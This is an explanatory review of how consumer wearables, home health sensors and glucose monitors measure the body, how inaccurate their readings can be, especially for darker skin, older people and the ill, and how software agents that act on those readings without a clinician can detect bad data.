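# AI agents acting on unreliable wearable and home health sensor data without a clinician

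## What the sensors report and what an agent does with it

Consumer sensors are measuring devices that people buy and use themselves, such as watches, rings, glucose sensors, home blood-pressure cuffs and mats that go under a mattress. Until recently a person looked at the number and decided what to do, but software now does part of that job. An agent is software that reads data, decides what to do and acts by itself. It can be a language model that writes advice or a fixed control program that sets a dose. Two kinds of agent already act on sensor data alone. Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems are pumps whose program sets insulin doses from a glucose sensor, and some watches call for help when their motion data look like a hard fall. No doctor or nurse checks the reading first, so the safety of the action depends on the quality of the reading and how the software handles a bad one.

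### From the body to an action

Lepley, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research*, describe a chain that runs from sensor to signal to algorithm to the bodily quantity of interest, and then to a decision. To measure heart rate, the light sensor on the back of the watch registers a change in brightness when a heartbeat pushes a little blood into the wrist. The manufacturer's program filters that signal, picks out the pulses and converts their spacing into beats per minute, which the watch displays and sends to the phone. *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* reports that raw sleep and activity data typically go through a phone app to a company's server, where proprietary algorithms produce the figures.

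Most agents get sensor data from the phone or cloud health record. The watches Apple (2026) announced in September measure heart rate every five seconds, and the company's software combines recent activity, vital signs and sleep into a readiness score from 0 to 10. The score comes with one of four recommendations, ranging from "Recover" to "Go For It". According to a footnote in the announcement, the Vitals app, which displays measurements such as overnight heart-rate variability, is for wellness only and not for medical use.

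*HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent platform that people can run on their own hardware, with every step of the data's path open to inspection. The watch collects readings into batches, and the phone relays them to a server. The server converts each device's format into a common one, drops duplicates and stores the rest in a database. A statistical rule that needs little computing power then checks the incoming data. When its condition is met, the rule triggers a language model, which queries the database over several steps and sends a message to the phone and watch. The user can therefore receive advice based on heart readings that no one has looked at.

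The designer decides how much of the original signal reaches the agent. *Bloom* (2025) describes a coaching agent whose language model can call a function that returns daily, weekly or monthly aggregates as text, with monthly as the default. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* that long summaries make trends steadier and tolerate gaps, but blur short events. That tradeoff is reasonable for exercise coaching, but an agent that has only the summary cannot tell whether one odd night came from a fever or a loose strap.

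### How the sensors work

Watches usually measure pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and records how much returns. Blood absorbs light, so less returns when a heartbeat fills the small vessels. *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring* (Fine, Branan and colleagues, 2021) describes the returning light as a pulsing part on top of a slowly shifting part, which depends on tissue, average blood volume, breathing and temperature regulation. The watch's software removes the slow part and counts the remaining peaks. Most devices use green light for heart rate because hemoglobin, the pigment in red blood cells, absorbs it strongly. Melanin also absorbs green light, which weakens the signal in darker skin. To measure blood oxygen, the device compares red and infrared light instead.

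The watch uses the same pulses to estimate heart-rate variability (HRV), the small changes in the time between heartbeats. It measures when each pulse reaches the wrist, and the time a pulse takes to get there from the heart also varies. Some watches can also take a single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity directly, between the wrist and a finger of the other hand, usually for 30 seconds while the wearer keeps still.

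A watch's accelerometer measures linear acceleration, often alongside a gyroscope that measures rotation. Both sensors measure the watch's motion, and software infers the wearer's motion from it. The software detects steps from the rhythm of the swinging arm, so it may record few steps for someone pushing a pram with still hands. Without a satellite signal, it estimates distance by multiplying the step count by a stride length modelled from the wearer's height and cadence.

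A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) has a thin sensor under the skin that carries an enzyme. The enzyme reacts with glucose in the fluid between the cells to produce a small electrical signal, which an algorithm converts into a glucose value every few minutes. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring* reports that insertion inflames the tissue, so the user waits 30 to 120 minutes for a first value, depending on the system. Later readings also lag behind blood glucose because glucose takes time to pass from blood into the surrounding fluid. Colobatiu, Mihaiu and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition*, put this lag at 5 to 15 minutes. Software cannot remove the lag, which matters most after meals and during exercise, when glucose changes quickly.

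Home blood-pressure cuffs mostly use oscillometry, and Dhamotharan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillometric blood pressure measurement*, set out the steps. The cuff inflates until it shuts the main artery of the upper arm, then deflates by 2 to 4 mmHg per second. As blood starts to push through, each heartbeat makes the cuff pressure wobble, and the wobbles grow, peak and fade. The peak gives a fair estimate of mean pressure. The two numbers people know, systolic and diastolic, come from an algorithm that manufacturers keep confidential, according to *History and evolution of blood pressure measurement*. The difficulty shows in the model that Dhamotharan and colleagues use:

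cuff pressure at the largest wobble = diastolic + (systolic − diastolic) × b / (b + c)

The terms b and c are the widths of the pressure ranges over which the artery stretches easily, b when cuff pressure is above blood pressure and c when it is below. Both widths vary between arteries, so an algorithm that applies population ratios misestimates blood pressure for some people, especially when their pressure is outside the normal range. Algorithms also differ, and *Home blood pressure monitoring* (2021) warns that accuracy shown for one device does not establish the accuracy of another, even from the same manufacturer.

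*Unobtrusive Sensing at Home Towards Healthcare 5.0* (Oliveira, Simões and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main types of contactless and built-in home sensors that pick up vital signs. Radar detects chest movement from reflected radio waves, but breathing can mask the heartbeat. Infrared motion detectors sense changes in heat as a person moves. Cameras derive a pulse from slight colour changes in the skin. *Lessons Learned From the Integration of Ambient Assisted Living Technologies* describes a project that put simple sensors in older adults' flats: contacts on the fridge and house doors, motion detectors in the kitchen, bedroom and toilet, and a fibre-optic pressure mat under the mattress to measure heart and breathing rate.

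### Measured and inferred numbers

A phone displays heart rate and sleep stages in the same way, but heart rate is much closer to what the sensor measures. Heart rate is a count of pulses, while a watch infers sleep stages from stillness and pulse. A laboratory identifies sleep stages from brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity, none of which the watch measures. Lepley and colleagues report that a person who lies awake without moving is therefore counted as asleep, which makes total sleep time too long.

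VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can take up in hard exercise, takes more steps to infer. A laboratory measures it from the breath of someone running to exhaustion. A watch relates running speed to heart rate during ordinary runs and extrapolates to an estimated maximum heart rate. Anything else that raises the pulse distorts the estimate. *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software may mistake the effect of heat or a slope for poor fitness. Watches also infer calorie figures, by combining pulse and movement with the age, sex, height and weight that the user entered.

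Stress and readiness scores are the furthest removed from what the sensors measure. Garmin's stress level, from 0 to 100, comes mostly from HRV, and *Toward burnout prevention with Bayesian mixed-effects regression analysis* calls the algorithm a black box. Readiness scores blend several such inputs with weights that differ by brand, so people in similar physical condition can get different scores. Lepley and colleagues note that there is no reference standard for testing these scores. They cite an evaluation of 14 composite scores from 10 manufacturers, which found that the weightings generally lacked published validation. An agent that reasons from a readiness score is using another program's conclusion as evidence, usually without access to what went into it.

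### Ways for a reading to be wrong

Random noise scatters readings above and below the true value. Oliveira and colleagues explain that near-infrared bedroom cameras are prone to it because hemoglobin absorbs less of that light, which makes the pulse hard to distinguish from the background. Averaging many readings reduces this error.

Averaging does not remove bias, an error that pushes readings in the same direction each time. The drug hydroxyurea makes Dexcom's G6 and G7 glucose sensors read falsely high, and Colobatiu and colleagues report that the manufacturer advises patients taking the drug not to base treatment decisions on the system. A pump dosing from those readings would deliver too much insulin. Bias that changes over time is called drift. Cuffless blood-pressure watches are the clearest example. They infer pressure from the timing or shape of the pulse wave, relative to an earlier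 calibration that becomes less accurate as posture, exercise or medication changes the arteries. In July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared one wrist system for home use on terms that specify recalibration every 24 hours.

Movement, pressure, poor contact or another disturbance can create a false pattern in the data, called an artefact. For example, a second person moving in a bedroom can contaminate the echo that a simple radar receives from the first. Missing data are readings that never arrive. In the study by Lambe and colleagues, 8 of 34 participants got no VO2 max estimate within a week of the laboratory test, because they wore the watch too little or recorded too few runs. Such gaps are rarely random, since people who run less are more likely to have no estimate.

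Unlike all of these, spoofing is deliberate. A person makes a system accept a false reading as real, for instance by putting their watch on a fitter friend to earn an insurance discount.

### How to state the size of an error

The trial by Lambe and colleagues serves as a worked example, because its averages look far better than its individual results. They compared VO2 max estimates from Google's Pixel Watch 3 with laboratory values in 26 healthy adults. The bias, the average of watch minus laboratory, was only −0.53 mL/kg/min. Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, whatever its direction, and it came to 4.42. Limits of agreement give the range that should hold about 95% of the differences between device and reference. One takes the bias and goes 1.96 standard deviations to either side:

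−0.53 ± 1.96 × 6.14, or −12.56 to 11.50

So a watch value of 45 fits a true value anywhere from about 33 to 58. High and low misses cancel out across a group, which is why Lambe and colleagues see a use for the estimates in monitoring populations and not in the care of an individual. An agent usually acts for one person, so the limits of agreement tell more about its risk than the bias does. The averages can also hide rare, large failures. Heart rate in the same trial had a mean absolute error of about 4 beats per minute, yet for two participants the watch strayed by as much as 61. (For glucose sensors, studies usually state the mean absolute relative difference, which is the average miss as a percentage of the reference value.)

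Alarms need other measures, since an alarm either goes off or does not. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system catches. Specificity is the share of non-events that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, and it depends on how common the event is. Suppose a rhythm detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% each, and 10,000 people wear it. If 100 of them have the condition, the detector flags 95 of those and also 495 wearers without it, so about one alarm in six is true. If 2,000 have it, the same detector produces 1,900 true alarms and 400 false ones, so more than four in five are true. A positive predictive value measured in a cardiology clinic is therefore a poor guide to how many alarms will be true among mostly healthy buyers.

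### What a clinician does with a doubtful reading

Doctors often see doubtful readings. They repeat the measurement, preferably with a better instrument, question and examine the patient, and discount a number that does not fit the other findings. Berg interviewed two physicians for the American Medical Association article *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables*. One of them, the internist Aliasgar Chittalia, asks whether the alert happened more than once and whether the patient has symptoms. He gives more weight to the trend than to a single value and says a device cannot replace a physical examination.

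Software can do much of this. It can wait for a second reading, compare the value with the wearer's own history, or request a cuff measurement or a finger-prick test. A language model can ask about chest pain or dizziness. The agent in *RubricsTree* (2026) fetches wearable data, judges whether they are enough for a sound answer, and fetches more if something is missing. Discounting a reading is harder because it requires information the sensors don't provide. An agent can allow for hydroxyurea's effect on a reading only if the patient's medication is in the record. The verifier that Liu and colleagues built into HiMe compares each number in an outgoing message with the query result behind it, which guards against invented figures but not against wrong readings that were copied accurately.

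An agent cannot examine a patient by feeling their pulse or noticing that they look grey. At best, it can talk the user through a substitute, which requires the user to be awake and able to answer. A person whose glucose drops during sleep, or who is unconscious after a fall, cannot help confirm the reading, yet acting without a clinician has the most to offer in these cases.

Many wearable users have no doctor checking their data, so if an agent doesn't check it, nobody will. Berg reports a 2026 survey of more than 2,200 physicians in six countries in which no more than 6% in any country said that wearable data were fully part of their clinical workflow. Chittalia also warns patients that clinics may not monitor data sent to their portals in real time.

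### Five levels of action

What an agent may reasonably do with an unconfirmed reading depends on what the action would cost if the reading were wrong. Five levels cover the range:

1. Record. The agent stores the reading, as HiMe's server does, and nobody need act on it.
2. Inform. It reports or explains a value. The research prototype of Xu and Heydari (2025), in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, writes and runs code on Fitbit data to answer questions such as how long someone has slept on average.
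3. Advise. It recommends something, as Apple's readiness feature does, and the user decides whether to follow.
4. Contact someone. It alerts a relative, a care service or an emergency line. The companion app in *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026), a design for low- and middle-income countries, lets users name escalation contacts for this purpose.
5. Change a treatment or device. It alters a dose or a setting directly, as an AID pump does.

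The levels are ordered by how far the agent's action goes before a person can stop it, and a higher level does not always mean greater harm. Bad advice to skip a medicine can do more harm than a needless phone call. The level also does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. An AID controller is a fixed program that cannot hold a conversation, yet it works at level five around the clock, while Xu and Heydari's far more versatile prototype goes no further than advice. A heart rate that is wrong by 15 beats per minute is harmless in a log, misleading in a training plan and possibly dangerous when used to decide on a drug change.

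## How accurate the readings are, and for whom

Heart rate is the best-tested measurement that a watch makes. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 earlier reviews covering more than 150 device series and found comparatively strong support for only two functions, measuring heart rate and detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Accuracy for everything else varied with the device, the activity and the wearer. The search dates from February 2023, so most of the devices are old, and the 42 reviews met on average only 44% of the applicable quality criteria. Newer individual studies give more precise figures, though mostly for small groups of healthy young adults.

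### Heart rate

At rest or during steady cycling, a good watch's heart rate readings agree closely with those from a chest strap, the usual reference, which detects the heart's electrical signal. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, tested three devices on 28 healthy adults with an average age of 25, who sat, pedalled for 40 minutes at four increasing intensities and then rested. The Apple Watch Series 8 had no average bias, with limits of agreement of −2.2 to 2.1 beats per minute. The limits were −3.6 to 4.4 for a Garmin vivosmart 5 and −6.5 to 8.0 for the SlateSafety BAND V2, an armband for monitoring people at work.

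An agent that reads these devices live would get larger errors. Mulholland and colleagues averaged the data over 30 seconds and removed outliers (1% of the Apple values, 2% of Garmin's and 3% of SlateSafety's) before the analysis. They also chose cycling because it keeps the arms fairly still. Kaplan and colleagues cite a review in which the Fitbit Charge 2 gave consistent heart rates on a treadmill but inconsistent ones during chores such as dusting.

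Heart rate readings are also less accurate when effort changes suddenly. *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* (2025) compares a Garmin watch with an ECG and reports an average bias between 1.15 and 10.82 beats per minute, depending on the phase of the test. The bias was largest when people started exercising from complete rest, because the optical reading lags behind a changing heart rate. An agent that looks for a sudden jump in heart rate therefore relies on the watch when its readings are among the least accurate.

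### Blood oxygen

*Agreement of consumer wearable pulse oximeters across activity conditions and skin pigmentation* (Miller, Whitney and colleagues, 2026) compared four consumer oximeters with hospital monitors in 49 volunteers, who sat, walked on a treadmill at 2.5 miles per hour and sat again. While they sat, the Garmin Fenix 7 read only 0.17 percentage points below the monitor on average, but its limits of agreement were −10.29 to 9.95 points. A wearer whose hospital monitor showed 96% could see anything from about 86% to 100% on the watch. The limits are uncertain (the lower one could lie anywhere from −14.5 to −5.1), so a few people with very poor readings probably account for much of the width.

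The Apple Watch Series 6 did better, at roughly 4 points either way. But it requires the wearer to keep still, so on the treadmill it produced only one reading out of 245, while the Garmin produced 82% of its readings. A missing reading is safer than a false one, as long as the agent doesn't treat it as a sign that the wearer is well.

Nearly all of these volunteers had normal oxygen levels, and the reference was another oximeter. Testing whether a device detects low oxygen requires sicker people and arterial blood samples. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip models this way, all of which the English health service had given COVID patients to use at home. The study collected 11,018 paired measurements from 903 intensive care patients. All five models read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was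 high.

Here are the limits of agreement for several devices, including the VO2 max trial from the previous section:

| Measurement and condition | Device and sample | Reference | Bias | 95% limits of agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, rest to hard cycling (beats/min) | Apple Watch Series 8, 28 adults | Chest strap | 0.0 | −2.2 to 2.1 | Mulholland and colleagues |
| Heart rate, rest to hard cycling (beats/min) | SlateSafety BAND V2, 28 adults | Chest strap | 0.7 | −6.5 to 8.0 | Mulholland and colleagues |
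| Blood oxygen, seated (points) | Apple Watch Series 6, 49 adults | Hospital oximeter | 0.20 | −3.84 to 4.24 | Miller and colleagues |
| Blood oxygen, seated (points) | Garmin Fenix 7, 49 adults | Hospital oximeter | −0.17 | −10.29 to 9.95 | Miller and colleagues |
| Blood oxygen, seated (points) | Zacurate finger clip, 49 adults | Hospital oximeter | 0.38 | −2.62 to 3.38 | Miller and colleagues |
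| Blood oxygen, walking (points) | Zacurate finger clip, 49 adults | Hospital oximeter | −0.35 | −6.05 to 5.35 | Miller and colleagues |
| VO2 max, ordinary runs (mL/kg/min) | Pixel Watch 3, 26 adults | Breath analysis | −0.53 | −12.56 to 11.50 | Lambe and colleagues |

### Heart-rate variability, sleep, energy use and VO2 max

Heart-rate variability depends on the exact time of each beat, so it is more easily distorted than heart rate. One missed beat merges two intervals into one of double length. A person's beats might come 1,000 milliseconds apart on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the watch misses one beat in 100 and the software fails to remove the double interval, the standard deviation rises to about 112, more than twice the true value. Kaplan and colleagues found only two reviews that assessed this measurement. One reported that an Apple Watch missed about 10% of beats,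 with more gaps at the start of a recording, but still judged the standard deviation acceptable.

The reviews Kaplan and colleagues examined consistently found that Fitbits overestimated total sleep compared with a laboratory sleep recording. Fitbits underestimated time awake during the night in "normal" mode but overestimated it in "sensitive" mode, so an agent that doesn't know the mode can't tell which way to correct the reading.

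Calorie figures have the largest errors. One review put the average error of Apple Watches between 14% and 211%, depending on the group and activity. At the upper end, the average error for a 300-kilocalorie workout would be more than 600 kilocalories. An agent has little basis for using these figures to set someone's food intake.

Two reviews reported average VO2 max errors below 10%, though one did not name the reference method and the other did not name the devices. For someone with a true value of 45 mL/kg/min, a 10% error is 4.5 mL/kg/min, almost the same as the average error in the Pixel Watch trial. Individual errors in that trial could be much larger.

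### Blood pressure and glucose

For home cuffs, the pass mark for validation gives a sense of how large the errors can be. The international standard, ISO 81060-2, requires at least 85 people, with trained observers listening through a stethoscope as the usual reference. The average difference may be no more than 5 mmHg and the standard deviation no more than 8. A cuff with no bias and a standard deviation of 8 therefore passes with these limits of agreement:

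0 ± 1.96 × 8, or about −16 to 16 mmHg

Such a cuff can show a true systolic pressure of 135 as 120 or 150. Repeated readings reduce the random error but not the bias caused by the user's arteries.

Cuffless blood pressure devices have been tested much less. In *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies*, Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues (2026) found 160 validation studies of consumer PPG devices for pulse rate but only seven for blood pressure, and those seven had 326 participants in total. In *HEART-Watch*, Kaetheeswaran, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that body height complicates blood pressure estimates because it affects how long a pulse takes to reach the wrist.

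The US Food and Drug Administration sets accuracy limits for glucose sensors that may send readings to an insulin pump. Across the measuring range, more than 87% of readings must fall within 20% of the laboratory value. Up to about one reading in eight may therefore be off by more than 20%, which at a true glucose of 100 mg/dL means a reading below 80 or above 120. When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, more than 85% of readings must be within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value. A manufacturing fault, such as the one in some FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, adds to these errors.

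### How pigment and blood flow could alter an optical reading

A simple model shows why skin pigment might matter less than people expect. Let T be the share of light that survives its passage through the pigment. The light that returns to the sensor is then

T × (D + A)

where D is the steady part and A the part that pulses with the heartbeat. To find heart rate, the software looks for the peaks of A. Darker skin lowers T, which makes the peaks smaller but does not move them.

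To find blood oxygen, the oximeter compares two colours:

R = (A/D in red light) ÷ (A/D in infrared light)

A calibration curve then converts R into a percentage. T multiplies both A and D, so it cancels out of each fraction, and in this model pigment changes neither reading.

Two things spoil the cancellation in practice. First, electronic noise and stray light do not decrease with T, so a weaker pulse is harder to detect. The software may then miss beats or mistake another signal for the pulse. Second, a light-emitting diode emits a band of wavelengths, not just one. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* (2024) describes a simulation by Bierman and colleagues in which the width of that band changed the size of an oximeter's bias. Melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths, so the red light that gets through has a slightly longer wavelength. Oxygen-poor blood absorbs less of this light,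 so the device overestimates the blood's oxygen level.

Poor blood flow directly affects A. In cold fingers, the pulse signal weakens while the steady light signal hardly changes, so noise makes up more of the ratio. Illness can have the same effect by lowering blood pressure.

If this account is right, darker skin should raise oxygen readings, especially at low saturation, when there is more oxygen-poor blood. The average heart rate reading should hardly change, but the heart rate data should have more gaps and wild values.

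### Oxygen readings on darker skin

Martin and colleagues measured skin tone with a colour-measuring instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. At the same arterial oxygen level, five fingertip pulse oximeters read between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points higher on typical dark skin than on typical light skin.

A difference of about a point can matter because the health service had told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues therefore calculated how often a device showed more than 94% when the blood sample showed 92% or less. Depending on the model, this miss rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. False alarms became rarer as skin got darker.

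Suppose a person's true oxygen saturation is 92% and readings scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 2 points. An unbiased device would read above 94% about 16% of the time. If every reading were 1.5 points higher, that share would rise to about 40%. An agent that calls for help at a fixed threshold would therefore miss far more emergencies in a group whose readings are too high by this amount, even though the average error barely differs between groups.

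EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco, seems to contradict this. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that oximeters read too low in every skin category, by a median of 1.7 points overall, and that the error was smaller on darker skin. *The digital divide in cardiovascular care* (Hon and Carr-White, 2026) cites the result as a reason not to overgeneralise from older concerns about skin tone.

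The two studies agree on the direction of the effect. Readings in EquiOx were also higher on darker skin, by 0.5 points after adjustment. That shift brings the average closer to the truth if a device reads low overall, but further from it if the device reads high. A fifth of the EquiOx readings were too high, and these were more likely in Black patients and those with dark skin, low oxygen, low body temperature or weak blood flow. An agent monitoring someone's oxygen could therefore miss a fall even when the device's average error is less negative.

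The effect also varies by model. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports tests of 34 oximeters on healthy volunteers whose blood oxygen researchers lowered in a controlled way. Eleven of the oximeters read higher, relative to true blood oxygen, on dark skin than on light. Eighteen could pass or fail the accuracy criteria depending on which volunteers the analysis included, so a pass is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Martin and colleagues report that the current international standard requires observations from only 10 people and sets no condition on their skin tone.

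Older evidence was less clear. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy* (2024), a systematic review, found a high risk of bias in 28 of 44 studies. Its volunteer studies disagreed about whether readings were too high or too low on dark skin, though most reported that they were too high. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* (2022), a meta-analysis, found that the average error was within international standards but called the spread of readings "unacceptably wide".

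Miller and colleagues found no significant link between skin pigment and error in their four consumer devices. But they had only 11 participants in the two darkest skin types, and readings scattered by 3 to 10 points in either direction while people sat. A study of that size could easily miss a one-point shift, so the result gives no reason to assume that watches are unaffected. Wrist sensors may be more prone to this error than finger clips because they use reflected light.

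### Heart rate on darker skin

Mulholland and colleagues cite a review of ten studies of heart rate accuracy. Four found lower accuracy on darker skin, four found no difference, and two had mixed results. The details of the newer work fit the physics better than that count suggests.

Mulholland and colleagues measured participants' skin pigment with a colour meter. Pigment had no effect on the average heart-rate error of the Apple or Garmin watch, and the armband's average error differed by about 1 beat per minute between the lightest and darkest skin. But the ten of 28 participants with dark skin accounted for 56% to 62% of the outliers, depending on the device, which is two to three times as many per person as the other participants. They also accounted for half of the unexplained gaps in the Apple data and 85% of those in the armband data.

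Hon and Carr-White cite this study when they write that skin tone doesn't appear to affect heart-rate measurement significantly. That is fair for the average error, but the average doesn't show the gaps or the outliers, and an outlier could set off a false alarm.

Hard exercise may widen the difference in accuracy between skin tones. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) compared the Fitbit Charge 5 with a chest strap in 25 young adults, grouped by the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types defined by how skin burns and tans. At rest, the average error was 2.3 beats per minute on light skin and 3.0 on dark skin, a difference that chance could explain. During the hardest cycling, it was 3.5 on light skin, 14.9 on medium skin and 16.5 on dark skin.

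The dark-skin average for hard exercise comes from 26 readings with a standard deviation of 26.5, so a few very large errors probably explain much of it. All eight people in the light group were women, against three of nine in the dark group, and the dark group had a higher average body mass index (BMI), so the study can't fully separate the effect of pigment from that of sex or build. The Garmin comparison with ECG found a skin-tone difference only when people increased their effort again after light activity, and 71% of those differences were under 5 beats per minute.

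Overall, the evidence supports trusting resting heart rate readings from these watches on any skin tone. Readings during hard exercise are less trustworthy on darker skin, though the difference varies by device.

### Age, sex, body mass and illness

Skin pigment has received the most attention, but age also matters. Kaetheeswaran and colleagues explain that older people tend to have weaker blood flow in the skin and stiffer arteries, which change the pulse wave that a watch records. They cite evidence that estimates of heart-rate variability are less accurate in people over 40.

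Slow walking causes large errors in activity data. Kaplan and colleagues report that the Fitbit One recorded zero steps for people walking at 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second, which is how fast some frail or ill people walk. An agent that raises an alarm when an older person stops moving could mistake a slow walk for no movement. Another review found step counts too high at speeds below 1 metre per second, so the direction of the error depends on the device.

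The accuracy of calorie estimates varies with sex and body mass. In one review, the Apple Watch overestimated energy use in women and underestimated it in men, with larger errors in men and in people with a higher BMI. But for heart rate, one review found that readings were more accurate in overweight people than in people of normal weight.

The effect of illness also varies by device and condition. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the Fitbit Blaze underestimated heart rate in people with heart conditions, and the Fitbit Charge HR did so in adults with cystic fibrosis during exercise. The Apple Watch 4 was more accurate in people with atrial fibrillation than in people without it. The Fitbit Ultra's readings differed more from sleep laboratory measurements in people with sleep-disordered breathing. These are old models, and the results may not apply to new ones, but they show that good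 results in healthy people do not always hold for people who are ill.

### Who the validation studies left out

For many users, nobody has measured the error. Schipper and colleagues examined 186 studies that tested PPG readings from consumer devices in 8,786 people. The median study had 30 participants, and about three-quarters of the studies used healthy groups. The median estimated share of participants over 65 was zero, even among studies that didn't bar older adults.

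Older adults made up 20% of participants across all the studies, but 97% of them were in studies of patients. The studies therefore provide some evidence about older adults with a disease and very little about healthy ones. People with obesity made up 14% of participants overall, with a median share of zero, and most of them were also in patient studies. Women were better represented, with an average share of 43%.

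Only 35 of the 186 studies reported skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. Among the 19 with enough detail to estimate the distribution, the median share of participants with each of the two darkest types was zero. Schipper and colleagues estimated these shares from published averages by assuming a bell curve, which probably overstates the share of underrepresented groups. The proportion of studies reporting skin type rose from 4% in 2019 to 38% in 2025, but the share of darker-skinned participants shows no clear rise.

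Reviews have the same gap. Of the 42 that Kaplan and colleagues covered, 3 (7%) examined race and 7 targeted people with a particular illness or health condition. The data that developers use to build algorithms are similarly limited. Kaetheeswaran and colleagues list twelve earlier public smartwatch datasets. Most have participants with an average age between 23 and 34, and only four include any details of race. Their own dataset, from a Google Pixel Watch, covers 40 healthy adults from eight self-identified racial groups, 16 of them aged 55 or older. It is useful, but too small to fill the gap, and it doesn't cover people who are ill.

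### Lower accuracy and missing evidence

If a user has dark skin and one of the five fingertip oximeter models that Martin and colleagues tested, a reading of 95% is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a light-skinned user. Because the error tends to make readings too high, the agent can give more weight to breathlessness or a downward trend. It should not simply subtract 1.5 points. Martin and colleagues say that no single rule could cover all cases, because the error changes with the model, the skin tone and the oxygen level.

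When no study has included people like the user, the agent does not even know whether the device reads too high or too low, so any correction would be a guess. A new watch may work well for a healthy 80-year-old woman, but limits of agreement from 25-year-olds on exercise bikes do not show that it does. The agent could instead gather evidence about her, for example by asking her to compare the watch with a chest strap at rest and on a walk. The comparison covers only those conditions, so a good match at rest is weak evidence that the watch is accurate during a fever or an irregular heart rhythm.

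Small studies that find no difference between skin tones provide only limited evidence that a device is equally accurate for everyone. The result from Miller and colleagues, based on 49 people, makes a very large pigment effect less likely in the devices they tested, at normal oxygen levels. The sample is too small to justify an agent recording that the devices work equally well on all skin tones.

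### Why an average error does not bound one person's error

If a watch's heart rate readings were always exactly right for 19 people and always wrong by 80 beats per minute for a twentieth, the mean absolute error would be 80 ÷ 20, or 4 beats per minute. That would look respectable in a validation study, but an agent relying on the twentieth person's readings would be useless, and that person could not tell from the average.

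Even limits of agreement pool differences across people and moments. About 5% of differences should fall outside the limits, and those may all come from the same few wearers. Relying on the limits also assumes that the conditions of use match those of the study.

Part of the error depends on the person, and part changes from one reading to the next. Hung and colleagues report both parts for the size of heart rate errors during exercise. After they adjusted for skin tone and intensity, the variance was 26.10 between people and 114.19 within a person, equivalent to standard deviations of about 5 and 11 beats per minute. Some wearers did have consistently worse readings than others, but the variation within one person was about twice as large.

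Mulholland and colleagues found that differences between people explained even less of the variation in error, only 5% to 7% after they removed outliers. Both studies used young, healthy volunteers in a laboratory, so these differences could well matter more in a more varied population. For heart rate during exercise, at least, an agent can judge a doubtful reading better from the signal at that moment than from the wearer's age or skin tone.

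## How a bad reading is detected

To find a bad reading, software can check the raw signal or the reported value, compare the reading with another sensor or a prediction, or run a detector trained on earlier data. Most of these methods find sudden faults far more easily than slow ones, and some wrong readings pass every check that uses only one sensor.

### Checks on the waveform

A signal-quality check decides whether a stretch of sensor data is good enough to use. For PPG, the check grades a few seconds of the light signal. In *PPG as a Bridge* (2026), a study of authentication between wearables, a segment counts as clean if its spectral score is above 0.4 and its template score is above 0.95. The spectral score reflects how much of the signal's power belongs to the pulse, and the template score reflects how closely the pulses match a standard shape.

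Other segments get a second test. They must contain at least two pulses that the software recognises with high confidence, and the intervals between beats must vary little and all be physically possible. The software repairs the segments that pass and discards the rest.

Commercial watches use similar thresholds, according to *Self-Supervised and Topological Signal-Quality Assessment for Any PPG Device* (2025). Engineers tune them by hand for each light colour and mechanical design, so a threshold tuned for one watch may not work on another. The paper proposes instead training a neural network on unlabelled 8-second windows, so that the network's internal description of the signal stays stable across device settings.

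Rhythmic movement can defeat these checks. A runner whose feet land 160 times a minute shakes the watch at a steady rate, and the resulting signal can look like a pulse of 160. *MoWaveQFormer* (2026) calls movement the dominant cause of poor PPG signals and reports that methods with fixed settings perform worse when movement and pulse share frequencies. The accelerometer can show that the apparent pulse matches the step rate, but this doesn't prove the reading is wrong, because the runner's heart may really be beating at 160.

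A check can also discard good data. A rule that requires regular beats may remove the segments that an atrial fibrillation detector needs. The right standard depends on what the agent is measuring. A missed beat matters little for average heart rate but a great deal for heart-rate variability. Yet *MoWaveQFormer* points out that a widely used public dataset labels each recording only as good or bad.

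A clean waveform doesn't guarantee a correct reading. An oximeter can read 1.5 percentage points too high on dark skin even when the pulse signal is flawless. An agent that receives only hourly averages has to rely on the manufacturer's check, usually without knowing what that check rejected.

### Limits on what a body can do

Plausibility limits require only the current reading, the previous one and their timestamps. The software rejects values that are impossible in a living person and changes too fast for the body to produce. A fall in glucose from 120 to 60 mg/dL in five minutes is 12 mg/dL per minute, much faster than glucose normally changes. Over an hour, the same fall is only 1 mg/dL per minute and could well be real. A program that ignores the timestamps would treat both cases alike.

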